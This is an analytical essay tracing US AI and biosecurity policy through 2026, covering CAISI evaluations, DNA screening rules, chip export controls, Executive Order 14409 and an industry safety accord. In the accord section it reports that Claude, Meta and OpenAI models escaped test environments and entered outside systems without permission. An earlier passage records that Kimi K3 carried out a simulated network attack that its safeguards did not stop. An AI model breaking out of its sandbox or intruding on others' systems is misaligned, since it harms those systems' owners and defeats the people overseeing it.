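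CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, carried out the next evaluation together. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models got past step 28. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. No one was defending the simulated network, so the result mainly shows a danger to small, poorly protected systems.

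The Wilson Center found no public evidence that agencies use these reports in decisions about purchasing or infrastructure. That may change, because NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems that agencies might buy.

### A halt on publishing

The Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese censorship and propaganda "as appropriate". The 2025 DeepSeek study covered censorship, but the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 did not. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask whether CAISI would test for censorship in future.

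In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), arguing that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). The halt was not complete, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Both were about Chinese models, so the White House may have been more concerned about findings on American ones.

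FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, which fits the duties it gave CAISI in June 2025. Scale is keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

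Secrecy is compatible with some of what the think tanks wanted. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had asked for regular reports to national security officials, and those could be classified. But if findings are secret, outside researchers cannot check them and companies cannot use them to avoid a risky model.

A White House order of 2 June put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of classified tests of hacking ability, though the AI Action Plan had given CAISI the leading role in evaluating models. Whitford and Dress wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (July 2026) that the White House's response to security flaws had "veered" from the plan.

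### CAISI's money, staff and independence

When the plan came out, staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned that it gave CAISI more work without a larger budget. Congress allots the center $10 million a year. A federal technology fund also lent it $10 million, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. The two figures are consistent if the first leaves out the loan, since both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Britain's institute also has more than three times the staff. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds IAPS and IFP.)

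In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI four days after he took over. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

CAISI has good technical staff but little say in decisions, and no agency or company has to act on its findings. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June, even though the center seems to have tested one of them days earlier.

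By late October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings that embarrassed technology companies. Others thought the center might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The arrangement partly resembles IFP's request that the center have direct access to senior officials, but an informal arrangement gives the center less protection because the White House can end it at any time.

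Only Congress can give the center a secure legal basis. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to offer. A separate draft would authorize $100 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that $20 million would let the center do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

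### Synthesis screening gets penalties

The audit's finding on synthetic DNA is out of date. In August 2026 the Wilson Center found that the Biden administration's 2024 framework still applied, and that the government had not added the enforcement the plan called for or a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. On 5 November the White House issued a new policy, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's May 2025 order on biological research.

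NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it will work. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.)

1. NIST writes standards for screening and tests the screening systems.
2. A supplier that wants government approval sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through one of those systems. It also checks who the customer is.
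3. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.
4. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy from an approved supplier.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. A new machine must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

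This goes further than the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. It gives Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) much of what it asked for in March 2025. It is less clear whether the plan's request that suppliers share information with each other was met, because the reports NTI describes go to the government.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that the policy sets a minimum length for screening and covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, since the policy encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford thought mandatory checks were real progress, but he did not know whether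 NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

Another drawback is the public list of approved suppliers, which the Department of Health and Human Services will keep, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest laboratories need the list to know where they can buy, but a supplier's absence from it may suggest weaker checks. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio warned against this kind of disclosure in a DNA security strategy it published on IFP's website in June 2026. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that one goal of the strategy was to keep bad actors from easily telling which suppliers might let an order through. The risk would shrink if every supplier had to screen orders, which two bills in Congress aim to require.

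The Sentinel Bio strategy came out more than a year after Trump ordered the new policy, so it can have affected only the details. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to security concerns in both parties, support from industry and biosecurity incidents. With that much support, the White House could well have acted without ARI's submission.

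### Information sharing and interpretability

The Wilson Center's account of the first year names dozens of programs but not the AI-ISAC, the plan's information-sharing center for critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* (2026), which lists the main federal AI programs launched since the plan, also omits it. Homeland Security may have done preparatory work that neither covers.

IAPS wanted the government to share threat information with AI developers themselves. The June 2026 order allows this in one area, since the director of the National Security Agency may give developers the results of the classified hacking tests but does not have to.

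The same two accounts mention no new program on interpretability, although the plan had recommended DARPA-led research on it. DARPA may be funding such work under existing programs, but neither account mentions anything as large as IFP had proposed. The National Science Foundation did put $380 million into its network of cloud laboratories, another of the plan's research proposals. That project had an agency ready to run it, which interpretability may have lacked.

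### High-security computing

IFP had asked the Defense Department for a highly secure pilot data center. In NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on national security, Trump instead told agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing. He also directed them to form security partnerships with private companies and to speed up their access to advanced models. A second memorandum, NSPM-12, dealt with cloud security for national security systems.

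A roadmap is an early step toward what IFP wanted, but agencies have to produce it, so it ranks one level above the plan's recommendation. NIST's nonbinding draft guide to data center security is another partial step.

The National Nuclear Security Administration has gone further for its own work by launching its first organisation-wide cloud service approved for secret nuclear information. It has published no figures on the service's use or performance. The service protects government data, whereas IFP was mainly concerned about the theft of models from the companies that train them. None of these measures gives those companies new security duties.

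### Chips for China

In March 2025, IFP, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and IAPS all asked for restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, and the administration imposed them the next month. On 15 April, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory speed or connection speed. The restriction also matched IFP's proposal to use memory speed as a test. But the leaders of the House committee on China had already asked for H20 controls in January.

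In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, two days before companies had to comply with it. IFP had based its proposal for conditional export controls on that system's limit of 1,700 chips per company. Without the limit, a buyer in Malaysia had no quota, so chipmakers had little reason to offer tracking in exchange for a larger quota.

The H20 restrictions lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. China's government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

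In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 has about six times the computing power of the H20, and its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, more than double the limit IFP had proposed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules to consider H200 licenses case by case. BIS kept the kind of memory test IFP had recommended but set the limit at 6.5 terabytes a second, more than three times as high as IFP's.

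The administration argued that if China could buy American chips, its AI companies would stay dependent on them and its own chipmakers would earn less. IFP shared some of this concern, but it had based its limit on the memory speed of the best Chinese chip, and the H200's memory was far faster.

By August 2026, the administration had abandoned the Biden-era worldwide licensing system for chips and allowed sales of a chip that Biden's rules had kept out of China. The Wilson Center understated these changes when it wrote that month that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden-era chip controls.

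**Location verification.** In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, head of OSTP, told Bloomberg that officials were discussing changes to chips that would make them easier to track. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. IFP had warned that kill switches would damage trust in American chips, and the episode showed that location tracking could cause some of the same suspicion.

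In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly by measuring message delays. FAI and IAPS had asked the government to study this method. Customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler could leave it out. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory.

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, about $235 million for 2026, an increase of some $44 million. That was more than the $32 million increase the Institute for Progress had supported. But the administration had asked for even more, so it is hard to credit think tanks with the result.

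**Remote access.** Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries and use them over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chips never enter China. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The think tanks' main chip proposals in March 2025 had focused on smuggling and on which chips China could buy. The rule more likely came from Congress, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January 2026.

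In early December, Congress was considering stricter export controls on AI chips as part of its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### Where each item stood in December 2026

| Item | Who had asked | What exists | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of foreign models | IFP, ARI, FAI | Published evaluations of three Chinese developers' models, then a reported halt | Administrative output |
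| Synthesis screening | ARI, CNAS | Mandatory policy for federal grantees, in full force from October 2027 | Binding instruction |
| Information sharing | IAPS, in a different form | No AI-ISAC in the main accounts of the plan's first year | Matching text |
| Interpretability research | IFP | No new program in those accounts | Matching text |
| High-security computing | IFP, IAPS | Order to write a roadmap, and a draft NIST guide | Binding instruction, with a draft output |
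| H20 restrictions | IFP, FAI, IAPS | Imposed in April 2025 and lifted in July | Binding instruction, since reversed |
| Location verification | IAPS, FAI, IFP | Optional software from Nvidia, and a bill in Congress | Matching text |
| Looser limits for tracked chips | IFP | Nothing, and the original limit is gone | None |
| More money for BIS | IFP, FAI | About $44 million more for 2026 | Binding instruction, through a spending law |
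| Limits on remote access to chips | Not a main request in March 2025 | License requirement since November 2026 | Binding instruction |

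## 2026: new federal orders on frontier models and the proposals that came before them

For its first sixteen months, the second Trump administration left frontier model testing to CAISI and to companies that volunteered. On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, to decide which models are unusually good at hacking. By December, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, and a federal task force was working out deadlines with them.

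| Date in 2026 | Measure | What the government must do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Build classified tests of hacking ability and a clearinghouse for software flaws | May give the government early access to models |
| August | Draft order for an industry self-regulatory body | Nothing, because the order stalled | Nothing |
| 29 September | Order on terminology | Write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" | Nothing |
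| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nothing | Promise four layers of controls and audits |
| 15 October | Charter of the Super Intelligence Force | Report on AI within 120 days | Talk to the task force |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Nothing | Agree to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month |

### What Executive Order 14409 says

The number 14409 belongs to the June order. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), describes a process for new models that runs roughly as follows:

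1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. A model that passes a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on is likely to qualify.
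3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The agencies had 60 days to set this up, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) works out as 1 August.

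The 30 days in the order run up to the model's release to trusted partners, though some of the coverage described them as a wait before publication. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else.

Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That is true in that the NSA must build its benchmark even if companies object, and it can test any model on sale. But no clause requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, so a company that stays out of the framework could release a model before the NSA has seen it.

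The other half of the order is about repairing software. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms reported ones and decides which patches should go out first. CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also had to help small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

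The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it mentions NIST's director only as the person through whom the Commerce Secretary is to be consulted.

I think PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) overstates the similarity when it calls the order "a full circle" from Joe Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. Biden's order required developers to report test results, while sharing a model under Trump's is voluntary. But the new order goes further in one respect, because officials can learn much more from 30 days with a model than from a test report.

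### Ninety days become thirty

eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports months of debate over the order inside the administration. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and Lawfare found the signed text nearly identical to it. But *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* describes a May draft with a 90-day review period, and calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change.

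Industry pressure is an obvious explanation for the cut, since a shorter review helps companies racing to release models, but neither account shows who asked for it. If a memo had proposed exactly 30 days of access before release to selected partners, that would be good evidence that it influenced the order. Neither the early-warning memo of 2024 nor the main requests that safety-minded groups made in March 2025 included such a window.

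### Older versions of the same ideas

Most of the order's other parts do have precedents among the proposals.

| Feature | Early-warning memo, 2024 | Requests of March 2025 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Compulsory reports, under a new law | Voluntary testing (IFP, IAPS) or compulsory disclosure (FAI) | None |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that advance the state of the art on tests of dangerous capabilities (FAI) | Those above a classified threshold on cyber tests |
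| Who judges the model | The developer tests it, and an office in BIS passes on the report | AISI (IFP), or the NSA for hacking (IAPS) | The NSA |
| Dangers | Six kinds, from chemical weapons to loss of control | Several, including cyber and biological | Cyber |
| Who arranges repairs | CISA, with the developer and infrastructure companies | Not a main request | The Treasury's clearinghouse, with CISA and the NSA |

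The early-warning memo's hypothetical case, a model that hacks without human help, is very close to what happened. The memo was right about the kind of danger that would come first, but wrong about the office, the legal basis and the company's duty to report, which were its most detailed parts.

Classified cyber tests by the NSA, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy requested in March 2025, are the closest match in the table. However, Biden had already directed the NSA to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities in his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The think tank may have been asking the new president to keep something the agency was already building, and NSA officials would have known about that assignment without the think tank's submission.

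The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted AISI to assess models and report to national security officials. Under the June order, those officials do the assessing themselves. This makes the results much more likely to reach people with power, which addresses IFP's worry about AISI, but it bypasses the technical team that IFP thought worth saving.

After the Action Plan came out, IFP published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals on AI for science and security. One of them, *The Great Refactor*, would use AI to rewrite important old code in a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws. Another, *Operation Patchlight*, would use advanced AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The Treasury's clearinghouse has the same general purpose as *Operation Patchlight*, and the order also directs the budget office to look for grant money for AI that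 detects vulnerabilities. But the idea was already common. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran a public contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws, and CISA already coordinated the disclosure of flaws that people reported. The Treasury's leading role is unusual and more likely reflects fear for the banks than the influence of a memo.

The Center for a New American Security wrote its November 2025 report on preparing for compulsory testing with roughly the situation of 2026 in mind. The June order creates some of what such testing would require, including tests, a threshold and officials who know how to apply them. It also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance requirement. Although the order rejects the step the report prepares for, it is compatible with the report's approach because a later president could revoke that sentence and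 keep the tests.

### Prepared memos or Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before others had a similar model. Less than two months later Trump signed an order about models with this ability.

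Mythos could have opened what John Kingdon called a policy window, in which officials took up existing proposals. Alternatively, the model's hacking ability may have alarmed them so much that they would have come up with these measures without those proposals.

Three features of the order favor Mythos as the explanation for it. The order came soon after Mythos, from an administration that had spent more than a year criticizing Biden for burdening developers. It deals with hacking and leaves out the other dangers in the memos, as one would expect if officials were reacting to a particular model. And its arrangement for trusted partners looks a lot like Project Glasswing, except that the government also gets access, before the partners do. This is the most specific resemblance in the comparison, and it suggests that federal policy was based on a company's practice.

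The memos also have some claim to influence, though a weaker one. Officials could learn about a problem and one way of handling it from Anthropic's decision, but not which agency should run tests, whether to measure training compute or capability, or how to organize repairs. Groups in Washington had been arguing about these questions for two years, and an official who had read their arguments could work faster. But officials also had Biden's memorandum, AISI's 2024 testing agreements and the companies' own request for voluntary government tests before release, which is close to what the order provides.

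*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two other proposals from around the same time: OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June, and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. OpenAI wanted "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. Khan places the blueprint a day after the executive order, but the order is also dated 2 June. The order's text had leaked eleven days earlier, so neither the blueprint nor the draft bill explains it.

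Dean Ball has described at length how he wrote the Action Plan, but no one who drafted Executive Order 14409 seems to have given a comparable account or credited a memo. Such an account would be better evidence of what influenced the order than a comparison of texts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official summary of the order, lists the Action Plan among the administration's earlier steps. This could link the order indirectly to safety-minded groups, since several of their requests had matched the plan. But a White House will naturally present a new order as a continuation of its own strategy, and the order gave the NSA work that the plan had assigned to CAISI.

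My best guess is that Mythos explains the timing and subject, and that existing government and company practices explain most of the design. The memos may have made some options familiar.

### From a self-regulatory body to a signed promise

The administration also considered an industry self-regulatory body, but The Information reported in August that a draft executive order for one had stalled. The usual American example of such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without an official text, the draft's details cannot be compared with earlier proposals.

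What came instead was shorter and weaker. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
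- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

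The executive order Trump signed that day is a separate document and does not concern testing. It replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that this is now the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. The order is the reason CAISI's newest name includes the words "Super Intelligence".

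Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to these failures, and the clause about unintended access fits that reading well. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outer two layers are meant to catch this kind of failure, since an internal team can do little if the executives it reports to ignore it.

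### Where the idea of AI auditors came from

Several proposals for private oversight of AI preceded the accord. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Ball published a voluntary version in April 2025. Under his plan, private bodies supervised by the government would set safety standards and check that developers met them, and developers that joined would get protection from some lawsuits. In September 2026, shortly before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a clearinghouse to accredit auditors.

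Ball, an advocate of private oversight, joined OpenAI that July to work on policy, two months before the company signed the accord. The idea could plausibly have reached the accord through him, but nothing public shows that he helped write it. The accord also lacks the distinctive features of these plans, since no public body licenses or accredits the auditors and companies get no legal protection in return for hiring them.

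Ordinary corporate governance is a simpler explanation for the accord's four layers. A company listed on an American stock exchange already has internal financial controls, usually an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. The accord applies the same layers to safety instead of accounting. Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia had worked this way for years and Anthropic was preparing to go public, so their lawyers could have drafted the list from familiar practice.

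The accord has no equivalent of the public board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect outside accounting auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this the "giant loophole" in the accord and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Avani Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably gain business from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. But the problem is real, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and under the accord the companies will also be developing the standards. FAS's clearinghouse would remove the choice of auditor by assigning one.

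At the signing, David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was still under discussion (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord also leaves this open, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

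### The task force and its deadlines

Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The other members include the Federal Trade Commission chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton ran the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows how outside audits work.

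Clayton said the task force aims to keep the country ahead in superintelligence and put "the interests of the American people" first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that it also aims to prevent "overregulation". The task force will consult religious organisations, among many others. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a religious advisory council in March 2025, but the administration had little need for the suggestion because it had its own Faith Office.

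The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day clock, which would run out on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
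- biosecurity and other uses of AI that can help or harm
- "model control and accountability"

The last item, "model control", may be the closest the administration has come to addressing AI that escapes human control, a subject the Action Plan left out. The phrase could equally mean deciding who is responsible when a model causes damage. But after models had broken out of their test environments at several companies, a report on "model control" could hardly leave out loss of control. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had urged the White House to address the subject in 2025, without success, and the incidents seem to have done more than their submissions to get it onto an official agenda.

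On 3 December the task force's chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord. Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and also accepted deadlines for internal controls, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a report by Semafor. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but they do not change the promises' legal status. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor who understands frontier models, agree on what the auditor may see and decide what the auditor will measure.

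### Licensing without published rules

A license normally comes with public rules, so a company can find out whether it needs one, what it has to show, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. Adam Conner argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the June order has created a "de facto" licensing system without these protections. He points out that the administration had still not released its framework in mid-October, ten weeks after it was due. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last point affects Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models and works with CAISI.

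The order's voluntary framework could come to work like a license. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, accepts that the order disclaims any licensing power but warns that its machinery "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". If banks, insurers and federal buyers began to ask whether a model had been through the NSA's review, developers that skipped it would lose sales, and skipping it would no longer be realistic. The government also has other ways to hurt a company that refuses, and it had already restricted access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June. The order offers no help to a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, because it creates no rights enforceable in court.

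The administration responds that companies remain free to refuse. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and it opens by promising not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. When the accord came out, the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

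The NSA has a good reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models on them, and attackers might learn which flaws the agency knew about. But this doesn't justify keeping the procedures secret, because the government could say which kinds of model it reviews, how long a decision takes and what happens afterward without revealing any tests. ControlAI, which did want licensing, at least put its thresholds in writing.

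The legal disclaimer is therefore accurate, but Conner's worry is still reasonable. Whether the system amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that declines, and the public record has no clear example yet.

### FAS's repairs to the order

The Federation of American Scientists responded to the order with a memo for officials, much as it had responded to elections. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, came out on 9 October and accepts the order's goals. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for trusted partners, even though they get the most advanced models before their competitors do.

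Liu's first proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint some of its federally funded research centers as third-party assessors. Outside organisations run these centers, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience with AI and cybersecurity. They take no money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, where an independent assessor examines a cloud service before the government authorizes it.

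This would protect the assessment from the companies better than from the government. A laboratory that depends on the Pentagon for most of its income may hesitate to tell the NSA, a Pentagon agency, that its benchmark is wrong. Liu counts the centers' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed. She concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. With access limited to 30 days, the assessor's work might also reduce the agencies' own testing time.

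Her other proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a regional power company could see whether it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could cite them. NIST could begin without a new law, and none of the criteria would need to be secret. This proposal is the easier of the two to adopt, and it would answer part of Conner's objection.

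Like the old Day One memos, this memo names the agency and the steps, but it starts from an existing government policy. One of the centers Liu recommends belongs to MITRE, which was the early-warning memo's fallback choice for coordinator in 2024.
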